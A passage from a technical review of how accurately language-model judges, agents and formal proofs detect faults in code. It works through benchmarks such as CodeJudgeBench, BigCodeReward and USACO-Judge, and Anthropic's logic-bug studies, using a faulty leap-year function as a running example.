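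The main difficulty is that two correct programs can be written differently. Correct answers to a school maths problem are the same number, but one correct leap-year function might check divisibility by 4, 100 and 400 while another uses a calendar library to check whether February has 29 days. The judge therefore has to decide whether the program behaves the same way as its own solution. It also does this by reading code, so it can be misled again, and the independence bound no longer applies. This may be why writing a complete program helped the 8B judge no more than writing an outline did.

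A user could instead run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. If the user tried every year from 2000 to 2399, the outputs of any correct leap-year function would differ from those of the faulty one for 2100, 2200 and 2300. For most software, however, the comparison, like other tests, could miss faults on inputs the user didn't try.

Committing to its own solution first made the 1.7B judge worse because most of its solutions were wrong. The same model had written the programs being judged, and about 30% of those were correct. Even if the independence bound applied, 30% accuracy would allow a false acceptance rate of up to 70%, well above the 44.5% that Zhou measured with ordinary judging. A wrong outline can also make a wrong program look better if both contain the same mistake.

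### Showing the judge what the program does

Running the program gives the judge evidence that doesn't depend on how the code reads. OpenAI's Codex reviewer improved when it could run code, but it gained access to the whole repository at the same time. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) better isolated the effect of execution by giving the same judges the same programs with and without the results of running them.

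The BigCodeReward benchmark uses 4,731 votes from a public website where people asked for a program, received versions from two unnamed models, ran both and voted for the better one. A judge reads both responses, chooses one or a tie, and scores a point when its choice matches the person's vote. In the second of two test conditions, the judge also receives the error messages, printed output or screenshots that the programs produced.

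Execution results helped 13 of the 15 judges. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's agreement rose from 58.7% to 66.2%, the highest score, and GPT-4o's rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. The largest gains were on requests for diagrams, where a screenshot shows what a reader would otherwise have to imagine from the code. On these requests, Qwen2.5-VL-72B went from 56.4% to 76.5%.

The other two judges got much worse, with InternVL3-78B falling from 57.3% to 46.8% and InternVL3-38B from 55.9% to 48.0%. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to instability when models have to combine text and images. The breakdown by task supports that explanation. InternVL3-78B lost 17 points on web pages and 20 on creative coding, but gained about 4 on problem-solving tasks, where the output is probably more often text. Developers who add execution results to a judge's prompt should therefore check that their model can use them.

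BigCodeReward measures agreement with people's preferences, not correctness. The voters had run the programs, so the second condition gave the judges some of the information the voters had used, including how attractive a page looked. The leap-year function would do well with such voters too, because a person who tried it on 2024 and 2025 would see two right answers.

### Hints from a tool with fixed rules

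Some faults follow patterns that an ordinary program can detect without running the code or understanding its purpose. Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (*Beyond Blind Spots*, 2026) used such a program to help language-model judges at IBM review newly generated COBOL, an old language that many businesses still depend on. Models have seen relatively little COBOL in training.

The researchers had experts study the errors that two of IBM's judges missed in 100 faulty programs. Many were omissions, such as code that never checked whether a file had opened successfully. The judges were better at assessing existing lines than at detecting missing ones, which is also the difficulty with the leap-year function. The researchers then wrote a checker that searches for more than 30 such problems and adds a short message about each one it finds to the judge's prompt.

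On 100 new programs with deliberate errors, four judges found roughly 45% to 63% of the errors without hints. With hints they found 48% to 74.1%, depending on the model and on how firmly it was instructed to address the hints. Most of the improvement came from errors that the checker had found and the judge had missed.

The true detection rates are probably lower than these percentages, because nobody had a complete list of the errors. Fandina and colleagues estimated the total for each program by combining what the checker found with what the unaided judge found, so an error that both missed doesn't count. Those two lists together therefore always contain 100% of the counted errors, and a developer who kept both would do better on this measure than the best judge with hints, at 74.1%. The argument for hints has to rest on other benefits, such as the richer explanations that the researchers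 describe.

Hints can also draw a judge's attention away from other faults. With hints, the judges repeated only about 45% to 70% of the problems they had reported without them. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation, since a model can report different problems each time it reads the same program. Running the judges twice without hints would measure that variation. In the meantime, it seems safer to run the judge once before giving it hints and keep those findings.

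### Working out a property and testing it

The COBOL checker could find only the kinds of fault that its developers had listed. A language model can instead work out what a program should do and write a test for it. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that does this for Python code.

A property-based test states a rule that should hold for a range of inputs, rather than checking chosen examples. A testing tool then generates inputs and tries to find one that breaks the rule. For the leap-year function, the rule could be that it returns true exactly when February has 29 days. Years drawn at random would often miss the fault, but a model that has identified centuries as a possible problem can restrict the test to multiples of 100, three-quarters of which expose the fault.

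The agent starts by reading the code, its documentation and the code that calls it. It proposes properties that this evidence supports, writes the tests and runs them. If a test fails, the agent considers whether it has found a bug or misunderstood the code, and may revise the test. It also questions tests that pass. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, a companion article by the same team, describes a case where the agent realized that its test was hiding every error, fixed the test and then found a bug.

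The agent, using Claude Opus 4.1, examined 933 modules from 100 Python packages and wrote 984 bug reports. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of the reports and judged 56% valid (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% both valid and worth reporting to the developers. They drew the 50 from the 80% that a model had rated highest, so the share of valid reports among all 984 may be lower. The reviewers often disagreed at first (kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

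Ranking the reports helped a good deal. The team used its review to write a 15-point scoring guide, then had the model apply it to every report. Of the 21 reports with full marks, 18 (86%) were valid and 17 were worth reporting. One real bug was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, where a function that should never return negative numbers sometimes did. The agent's proposed fix was wrong, but NumPy's maintainers accepted a different one. Reports cost $5.56 each on average, or about $10 per valid bug if 56% of all the reports are valid.

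A failing test is strong evidence about what the code does, but it doesn't establish what the code should do. The agent correctly reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, but the maintainers said this was intended, because of a difference between calendars. In another case, the agent expected an object called `LookupDict` to behave like a Python dictionary, as its name suggests, but its maintainer had never meant it to. In the Anthropic experiment that Help Net Security describes, supplying the property the code should satisfy raised the number of known bugs that code review found from 11 to 20 out of 21.

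The agent's silence, like a critic's, is weak evidence, because it tests only a few properties before it stops.

### Formal proof and the wrong specification

Machine-checked proofs, which show that code has a stated property on every input, are the strongest form of independent checking. A language model can write the proof without anyone having to trust the model. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model hallucinates, because the proof checker, the program that verifies each step, will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again. The false acceptance rate for the stated property is close to zero.

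Such proofs used to take experts years, but models have made them much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, working on the compiled code. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover every input under 64 MB. For each of the 239 entry points, they rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers write into their code).

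The work also uncovered bugs that testing had missed for years. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), one bug, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. The guarantees, according to the article, apply to single-threaded programs for one type of processor, RISC-V, in a model of the Linux operating system.

A proof that a program is safe to run can leave open whether the program is correct. The leap-year function would be easy to prove safe in this way, because it never crashes or misuses memory, and the stated property doesn't cover which years are leap years.

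Even a proof of correctness covers only part of a working system. AI agents wrote lean-zip, a library for compressing files, and proved in the language Lean that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original, for files under 1 GB. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes describes setting a Claude agent to attack the library. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered: a crash in the part that reads archive files, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program relies on.

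An error in the specification does more damage, because faulty code can then be proved to meet it. Suppose a programmer believes that every fourth year is a leap year and specifies that the function must return true exactly when the year is divisible by 4. A function that follows this rule has a valid proof even though it wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, and a function that handles 1900 correctly can't have one. The proof checker can't detect the mistake because it only compares the code with the specification.

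A true statement can also be too weak. On its own, the lean-zip theorem would hold for a pair of functions that returned every file unchanged and compressed nothing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and what to assume. They work for a company that sells verification, but their argument is reasonable. They also think AI-written proofs are already excellent for finding bugs, even when they don't establish that a program is correct, because writing a formal statement forces people and models to spell out their assumptions.

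Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how a blockchain's developers found a flaw in the design of its balance checks while trying to prove a property of them, before anyone had written the code. That proof was about a simplified model of the checks, so the developers later had to prove separately that the C++ function was equivalent to the model.

When nobody has proved that a system's formal version matches its paper and code, a person has to check by reading them. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces evidence that a particular model wrote a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the system exists as a paper, a formal version in Lean and executable code, and the team doesn't promise that all three agree. Someone has to read the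 Lean statements, and the team supplies a visual guide to help.

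## How often verdicts on short programs are right

Very little software has a formal statement of correctness that anyone could prove, so developers usually have only a judge's verdict to rely on. The accuracy of these verdicts can be measured most reliably on contest problems and programming exercises, because the programs are short, the task descriptions are fairly complete, and hidden tests or known bugs show whether each program is correct.

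### How CodeJudgeBench makes its pairs

In July 2025 Jiang and colleagues released CodeJudgeBench, a set of 5,352 pairs, each with one good answer and one bad one. The pairs come from 1,055 problems that appeared on contest sites between May 2023 and April 2025. In 2,103 of the pairs, the judge chooses between two programs for the same problem. To make these pairs, the researchers had seven strong models write several programs per problem and ran LiveCodeBench's hidden tests on each program. They then randomly picked one program that passed and one that failed. They dropped any problem for which all the programs passed or all failed.

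Another 2,409 pairs concern repairs. The researchers gave a model one of the failing programs with its error message, collected several attempted fixes, and paired one that passed with one that failed. The last 840 pairs contain predicted outputs instead of programs. A model predicted each output from a problem and a test input, and the judge has to pick the correct prediction.

The researchers told general-purpose judges to write their own answer before choosing, so the results already include a form of commit-first judging. The judges could not declare a tie. Each judge saw every pair twice, once in each order, and its score is the average over the two orders, so guessing gives 50%.

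| Judge | Type | Choosing a program | Choosing a repair | Choosing a test output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Reasoning model | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | Reasoning model | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Small reasoning model | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Trained as a judge | 59.5% | 59.3% | 49.2% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | No extended reasoning | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |
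| AceCodeRM-32B | Reward model for code | 57.8% | 51.5% | 56.6% |

Every judge that did not reason at length scored below 60% on pairs of programs, including AceCodeRM-32B, a reward model trained on 89,000 pairs of good and bad code. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote those pairs, so AceCodeRM-32B may have learned to recognize cruder mistakes than the ones in CodeJudgeBench. Training a reasoning model to judge did not reliably help either. RM-R1-32B scored 66%, and the model it was built from scored 67%.

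These results are for 2025 models and depend heavily on which model wrote the code. Across 12 judges, average accuracy was 79% on programs by Claude-3.7-Sonnet but only 62% on programs by Gemini-2.5-Pro. Jiang and colleagues suspect that judges respond to coding style as well as correctness. The way they built the pairs may also explain part of the difference, because a stronger generator solves the easy problems every time, so those problems drop out, leaving harder ones.

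### Why the scores on "hard" pairs are so low

Jiang and colleagues also sorted the pairs into easy, medium and hard. Gemini-2.5-Pro chose the correct program in 99% of the easy pairs, 90% of the medium ones and 62% of the hard ones. Many judges scored below 50% on the hard pairs, which looks worse than guessing.

Part of this comes from how the researchers defined difficulty, which was by how many of the strongest judges chose correctly. Suppose five judges choose by tossing coins, and a pair counts as hard if at most one of them gets it right. The judges would average about 17% on the hard pairs, even though every pair is equally difficult. The overall figures don't depend on this definition, so they are the better guide to a judge's accuracy.

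Chance can't fully explain the low scores on the hard pairs, though. Claude-3.5-Sonnet was probably too weak to be among the judges that defined difficulty, so if the pairs were hard only by chance, it should have scored at least 50% on them, but it scored 44%. Some of these pairs must contain a wrong program that several models prefer for the same reasons. AceCodeRM-7B, which scored close to chance on all kinds of pairs, got 51% on the hard ones, higher than most of the reasoning models.

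In *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026) found the same pattern when they reran part of the benchmark with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The judges were right on 94.3% of easy pairs, 75.0% of medium pairs and 45.1% of hard pairs.

### The order of the two programs

Swapping the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Claude-3.7-Sonnet and RM-R1-32B were more accurate when the correct program came second. Qwen3-32B was more accurate when it came first, except on repairs, where the reverse was true. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the least affected.

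A judge that is right 89% of the time in one order and 75% in the other must change its choice on at least 14% of the pairs when the order is reversed. The true share may be much higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The judge's average accuracy is 82%, which a judge that always makes the same choice in both orders could also have.

A stricter measure counts a choice only if the judge makes it again when the two options switch places. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports both measures, using developers' preferences as the labels. On code completions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 54.2% under the stricter measure, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 68.1% to 55.6%. A developer can apply the same check by running every comparison in both orders and treating a changed answer as no answer, which doubles the number of judge calls.

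The published version of CodeJudgeBench, which Jiang and colleagues presented in July 2026, still covers 26 judges. It adds a test that renames variables. Renaming them also affected the verdicts, even though it doesn't change what the program does.

Small inconsistencies matter more when a judge has to choose among many programs. If a judge is right on 80% of pairs and its errors are independent, it will prefer a correct program to all four incorrect ones only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). In the best-of-five test on programs by Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best judge succeeded 44% of the time. On programs by Claude-3.7-Sonnet, the best judge succeeded 82% of the time.

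### Judging programs one at a time

When Jiang and colleagues had judges score programs one at a time, about half the pairs tied. QwQ-32B gave the correct program the higher score in 46% of pairs and the wrong one in 7%, so it was right 86% of the time when its scores differed. Breaking the ties with a coin toss would bring its accuracy to about 69%, compared with 77% when it saw both programs together. For Qwen3-14B, the corresponding figures are 69% and 72%.

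Much of the apparent advantage of pairwise judging therefore comes from forcing the judge to choose. A finer score, such as SWE-RM's probability, would also produce fewer ties. But R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did poorly even when its scores differed, giving the wrong program the higher score in 31% of pairs and the correct one in 21%.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, reached a less favorable view of pairwise judging. They scored 450 model answers by hand, covering code translation, code generation and code summaries. The best judges' individual scores correlated with the human scores at 0.81 for translation and 0.69 for generation, where 1 would be perfect. The 0.69 is only slightly higher than the 0.65 reached by a simple measure of how much text an answer shares with a reference solution. In pairwise comparisons, the judges were often inaccurate and often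 changed their choice when the order of the answers was swapped. These judges could declare a tie, and the human scores measured general quality, so the pairwise result doesn't directly contradict CodeJudgeBench.

Splitting a verdict into smaller claims can make ties much more common. Aly and colleagues tested MARCH, a system in which one model gives an opinion of a program, a second turns the opinion into a list of claims, and a third checks the claims without seeing the opinion. The program with more confirmed claims wins. MARCH was right on 20.7% of the CodeJudgeBench comparisons, while the same models were right on 73.4% when asked directly. It declared a tie in at least 78% of comparisons, usually because it had checked the same claims for both programs. Skipping the comparisons with identical claims raised its accuracy to 36.9% on the half that remained.

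### Judges that reject correct code

A developer with one program to check needs a judge that can tell whether to accept it, and pairwise accuracy doesn't measure that ability. Jin and Chen tested it directly in March 2026, using pairs of correct and buggy programs from three collections of short Python tasks: HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Five models judged every program under three sets of instructions. The first asked only for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the code met the requirement. The second also asked for an explanation. The third asked for the verdict and then, if it was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

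The judges rarely accepted buggy code, but they often rejected correct code. The table shows the false rejection rates on MBPP, the largest collection.

| Judge | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
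| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

Asking for an explanation reduced false rejections slightly or moderately for two of the judges. Asking for a fix as well raised the false rejection rate above the verdict-only figure for all five. It also lowered GPT-4o's false acceptance rate from 3.7% to about zero. If 800 of 1,000 programs were correct, GPT-4o with the longer instructions would stop about 7 more wrong programs and reject about 416 more correct ones.

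Jin and Chen sorted the explanations that judges gave for 4,190 false rejections. In nearly half, the judge claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the code would fail. In another 14%, the judge relied on a requirement that was not in the task. For example, a judge might reject a correct leap-year function because it doesn't accept years written in words. The judge claimed an error at a boundary in about 13% and misread the task in 12%.

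Some of these rejections may be reasonable. Jin and Chen note that a task description can allow several behaviors, while the supposedly correct program implements only one. All five judges rejected more correct programs on MBPP than on HumanEval when they gave only a verdict, perhaps because MBPP's descriptions are less specific. But ambiguity can't explain why GPT-4o rejected more than twice as many of the same programs under one set of instructions as under another.

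The judges' explanations were also unreliable. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 cases, and in 93% of those it had rejected code that its explanation supported. When judges correctly rejected buggy code under the longest instructions, their explanations described the right symptom more than 90% of the time but identified the right type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and collection.

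Jin and Chen undid many false rejections by running the judge's proposed fix. If the original program passed the tests and the fix behaved identically or failed, they overturned the rejection. This cut the average false rejection rate on MBPP from 69.0% to 28.9%, and false acceptance never rose by more than 2.5 points. However, the method uses the benchmark's own tests along with new ones GPT-4o wrote, and a developer who already has good tests has much less need for the judge.

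### Why reasoning helps when explaining doesn't

Asking for explanations made judges worse, yet the best judges on CodeJudgeBench reasoned at length. The order of the steps probably explains most of the difference. A language model writes one token after another, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can't change it, whereas a reasoning model works through the code before it answers. Jin and Chen's longest instructions also described in detail what to do after a "no" but required nothing after a "yes", which may have made "no" more likely.

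In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b judge whether 498 of its own programs were correct, first with an immediate yes or no and then after reasoning for about 1,100 tokens. Its balanced accuracy rose modestly with reasoning, from 62.4% to 67.8%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct programs accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected.

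The two benchmarks also measure different abilities. A judge that becomes stricter about every program will reject more correct ones, but it may still make the same choice between two programs. Instructions could therefore make a judge's acceptance threshold much worse without changing its pairwise accuracy.

Campos and colleagues found that some models accept too many programs and others too few. Qwen3-Coder-30B accepted 72% of its programs on BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, although only 40% passed the tests. On LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss-20b accepted 45% when 80% passed. The same acceptance rate would therefore imply quite different pass rates for the two judges. Both models judged without reasoning, and their balanced accuracy across the benchmarks and three programming languages was between 57% and 74%.

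### Judges of 2026

More recent models do much better, at least on contest problems. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) built USACO-Judge from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad, with 900 programs by five models and five human competitors. Two-thirds of the programs are wrong, ranging from near misses to programs that fail most tests. A judge sees one program at a time and accepts or rejects it. When rejecting a program, it should also supply a legal input on which the program fails. The judges in the table could not run any code.

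| Judge | Correct verdicts, easier problems | Correct verdicts, harder problems | Wrong programs with a valid failing input, harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 82.4% | 87.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 94.1% | 80.6% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.7% | 82.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 66.9% | 36.8% |
| Rejecting everything | 66.7% | 66.7% | none |

The highest score on the harder problems was 90.8%. Because so many programs in the collection are wrong, the last row of the table gives the score of a judge that rejects everything. GPT-OSS-120B scored lower than that judge on the easier problems and only matched it on the harder ones.

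The figures also imply that strong judges still reject correct code. The harder set has 630 programs, of which 420 are wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 gave about 519 correct verdicts and found a failing input for about 368 of the wrong programs. Judges supply such inputs only for programs they reject, so at least 368 of its correct verdicts were rejections. At most 151 of its correct verdicts were therefore on the 210 correct programs, which means it wrongly rejected at least 28% of them.

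Making a judge stricter can cause it to reject many more correct programs. Deng and colleagues trained a judge, Arbiter, which can run code, and tried adding a penalty for accepting wrong programs. On the harder problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of correct programs that Arbiter accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. The researchers left the penalty out of the final version.

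Choosing among several programs now looks much easier than it did in 2025. In *JURIST* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), judges chose among four programs written by a DeepSeek model for each of 131 LiveCodeBench problems. A random choice was correct on 76.0% of problems, and a perfect judge would have been correct on 87.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was correct on 86.3% when it compared the programs in pairs and on 84.7% when it looked at all four together.

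That is nearly perfect, but all four programs passed on 63.4% of the problems and none passed on 13%. The choice mattered on only about 31 problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose wrongly on about one of them. The problems also date from early 2025, so the model may have seen solutions during training. Qin and colleagues' JURIST, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters trained specially for the task, reached 84.7% for $0.23, compared with $106 for Claude Sonnet 4.6's pairwise comparisons. Special training can evidently work much better than it did for AceCodeRM, although JURIST had learned from earlier problems in the same collection.

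### Whether confidence reveals the wrong verdicts

A judge that is wrong 20% of the time would be much more useful if its wrong verdicts had low confidence, because a developer could then check only the low-confidence verdicts. Campos and colleagues measured confidence as the probability each model gave to its chosen answer, yes or no. Confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating correct verdicts from incorrect ones, with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.67 depending on the model and benchmark.

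A confidence score that the model writes in its response may be no better. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) studied general multiple-choice questions and found no clear difference in confidence between correct and incorrect answers. For one group of wrong answers, the models' confidence was almost zero when the answer appeared to come from the user, but up to 60% when it appeared to be their own. The study did not cover code, but this difference is a reason to be careful about relying on a model's confidence when it checks its own work.

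A model's internal values contain more information than its answer. Campos and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the values a model computes just before its verdict, and some of them predicted whether the verdict was right with an AUC above 0.8. The classifiers did not transfer to different kinds of task. Those trained on Qwen3-Coder-30B's LiveCodeBench verdicts had AUCs of only 0.45 to 0.49 on BigCodeBench, slightly worse than guessing.

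Another of their experiments supports the suspicion, raised by the SWE-RM results, that a high AUC may come mostly from recognizing easy problems. They used Qwen3-Coder-30B's internal values to predict whether its programs were correct. The AUC was 0.886 with values taken after the model had read both the problem and the program, and 0.891 with values taken before it had written any code. When they compared a correct and an incorrect program for the same problem, the AUCs were 0.553 and 0.514, respectively. A score that mostly identifies easy problems could still help a developer decide which tasks need more testing.

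### Faults on inputs outside the tests

Because CodeJudgeBench takes its labels from tests, Gemini-2.5-Pro's 82% doesn't show how well it detects faults that tests miss.

Deng and colleagues also ran their judges on UOJ-Bench, which contains faulty submissions to the contest site Universal Online Judge. The standard tests caught 479 of these programs. Another 1,046 passed the standard tests, but a user of the site later found an input that broke them. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 85.0% of the first group and 75.7% of the second, wrongly accepting the rest. It found a valid failing input for 77.0% of the first group and 67.1% of the second. The best judge rejected 91.9% and 89.9%, respectively.

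The faults that the tests missed were only somewhat harder to detect, which is encouraging for judging without execution. But every program in UOJ-Bench is wrong, so a judge can score well by rejecting programs indiscriminately. Qwen3.6-35B, a much smaller model, rejected about 87% of both groups without running code, but found a failing input for only 17% of the first and 11% of the second. The second group also includes only faults that a person eventually found.

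A failing input can support a judge's verdict and also correct a benchmark's labels. In USACO-Judge, Deng and colleagues count a program that passed the official tests as wrong if a judge rejects it and supplies a legal input that breaks it. CodeJudgeBench does not correct its labels this way.

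## How many faults model reviewers find in real codebases

Changes to real software often lack the precise specification that contest problems have, and the project's tests are a poor substitute. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches, without telling them which patches came from a model. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some rejections were for poor style, but many were for patches that didn't fix the problem. The maintainers' verdicts were noisy, since they approved only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had adopted, and METR adjusted its results for this.

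Measuring a reviewer's recall on real code therefore requires other labels. Anthropic's study of logic bugs, published in December 2026, used faults that developers had already found and fixed.

### Rediscovering 21 old bugs

A logic bug makes software break one of its invariants, usually without a crash. Anthropic notes that these bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The leap-year function has a logic bug.

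The researchers collected 21 logic bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database engine SQLite, eight in the PNG library image-png, and four in the compression libraries zstd and Brotli. According to Help Net Security, the model in each trial received the source code from before the fix and could submit up to 1,000 inputs. A bug counted as found if any input gave a different return value or output in the fixed version. The model had three runs at each bug and needed only one success.

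For the leap-year function, the fixed version would include the century rule. An input of 1900 would count as a success because only the old version returns true for it, but 2024 would not count because both versions return true.

This grading doesn't depend on the project's tests or on anyone's opinion of the model's explanation, but a model can succeed by luck. For example, a model that hasn't identified centuries as a possible source of error could submit every year from 1501 to 2500 and succeed. The researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the invariant. That is probably safe for most bugs in a database engine, where few inputs would trigger a particular fault by accident. The grading also ignores inputs that reveal no fault, so it measures recall but not precision.

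Anthropic compared four methods of finding bugs with a model. In agentic code review, the model reads the code, identifies possible bugs and tests for them, so this is not purely execution-free judging. In an informal correctness proof, the model writes an argument that the code obeys its invariants, without using a proof checker, and a gap in the argument points to a possible bug. The other two methods combine the model with an older tool, either fuzz testing or a symbolic execution engine. The engine treats the program's inputs as unknowns and solves for values that would make the program break a stated condition. The table shows the results for Claude Mythos 5.

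| Method | Found from the code alone | Found when told the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading, of which the engine confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The symbolic execution result shows that adding tools to a judge can lead developers to discard real bugs. The model found 13 bugs by reading the code, but a developer who kept only those the engine confirmed would have discarded 11 of them. A verdict is more trustworthy when a tool confirms the bug, but a tool may fail to confirm a real bug because it can't handle the code.

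### How much the missing rule explains

Code review missed ten bugs when the model was not given the invariant and one when it was, so the invariant made at least nine of the ten findable. In those cases the model could follow the code well enough, and much of the difficulty was working out what the code was supposed to do. Anthropic's researchers also identify forming a hypothesis from the source code alone as a continuing challenge.

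However, an invariant taken from a known bug also hints at where to look. Telling a model that century years are a special case almost reveals the fault in the leap-year function. SQLite must obey very many rules, and a developer who doesn't know about a bug can't tell the model which rule the code breaks. A fairer test would mix the relevant invariant with a hundred that the code obeys. The rule itself would explain the improvement if the model still found 20 bugs, but most of the improvement would have come from the hint if it found 13.

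A smaller experiment shows that a specific question can help models find faults they miss in an ordinary review. In *The Bug That Shipped*, Vagabond Research had five models write code for ten situations that often cause failures in live systems, then review it. In an ordinary review, they caught the critical failure 13% of the time. One program resent failed requests after fixed delays of one, two and four seconds. If a server went down, thousands of clients would retry at the same times and overwhelm it as it recovered. The models called the logic sound. When asked what would happen if 1,000 clients hit the server at once, they all explained the problem and recommended random delays.

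The question about 1,000 clients nearly contains the answer, so success on it is weak evidence about open-ended review. The 13% is more informative. The models knew about this kind of failure but mostly didn't apply that knowledge until prompted.

Having the invariant helped proofs more than code review, raising the number of bugs they found from 8 to 21. This makes sense because a proof needs a statement to prove, and a model without one has to guess it. That need may also explain a claim by the blockchain developers at Category that otherwise seems to conflict with Anthropic's unaided results. Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) reposts their statement that leading models often missed bugs in ordinary review of their C++ code but found them when asked to construct proofs. Category had a clear property to work from, that any transaction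 the network accepts must be able to pay at least its fees when it runs. Its case was therefore closer to Anthropic's second condition, where proofs did slightly better than review. The developers' claim rests on experience, not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic's search for unknown bugs fits the same pattern. The search used informal proofs and found more than 100 bugs in the Linux eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel, and several dozen in the Rust compiler. Both have a central rule that is obvious without inside knowledge of a company. The verifier must never accept an unsafe program, and the compiler must never let safe Rust code use memory that the program has already freed.

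### Newer models and remembered bugs

Language models have quickly become better at unaided code review. In a test of nine models on 21 bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

To check whether newer models were remembering the bugs, the researchers asked each model about all 21 without showing it any code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Sonnet 5 recalled three, but it also claimed to remember invented bugs about as often, so these may have been guesses. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024, and at most one of the 11 disclosed afterward. Every model failed to recall the same nine bugs, all disclosed after 2024.

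| Model | All 21 bugs | The nine that no model recognized | The other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 15 | 5 | 10 |

The rise from zero to five on the unrecognized bugs is good evidence that the models have become better reviewers. It isn't conclusive, because a model might remember a bug only when it sees the code. Mythos 5.2 found 83% of the other 12 bugs and 56% of these nine. Memory may explain the difference, but the 12 may also be easier, since Opus 4.5 did better on them too and recalled none of the bugs. With only nine bugs, finding five is compatible with a true detection rate of anywhere from about 27% to 81%.

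The choice of projects probably inflates the models' results. PNG, zstd and Brotli files follow published standards, and SQLite has extensive public documentation, so a model may have learned many of the invariants in training, which is less likely for a company's private billing rules.

The trials also found 316 distinct bugs outside the benchmark, all in older versions of the software. The 21 chosen bugs were therefore a small part of the code's faults, and finding 15 of them doesn't mean finding 71% of the total. A language-model judge verified the extra bugs. Maintainers had already fixed or known about 189 of them, which is stronger evidence than the judge's verdict. Anthropic was still reporting the other 127.

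### What people find when they check the reports

In the largest human check of a model's bug reports, outside firms examined 1,900 of Claude Mythos Preview's 23,019 reports and confirmed 90.8%. A breakdown in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) shows how far this sample was from random.

Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the vulnerabilities as high or critical in severity. Six security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of these, about 28%. The remaining 150 or so of the 1,900 reviews covered only roughly 1% of the other 16,817 reports. The 90.8% therefore applies mostly to reports that the model considered serious. If only half of the unreviewed reports were real, the precision of the whole collection would be about 53%.

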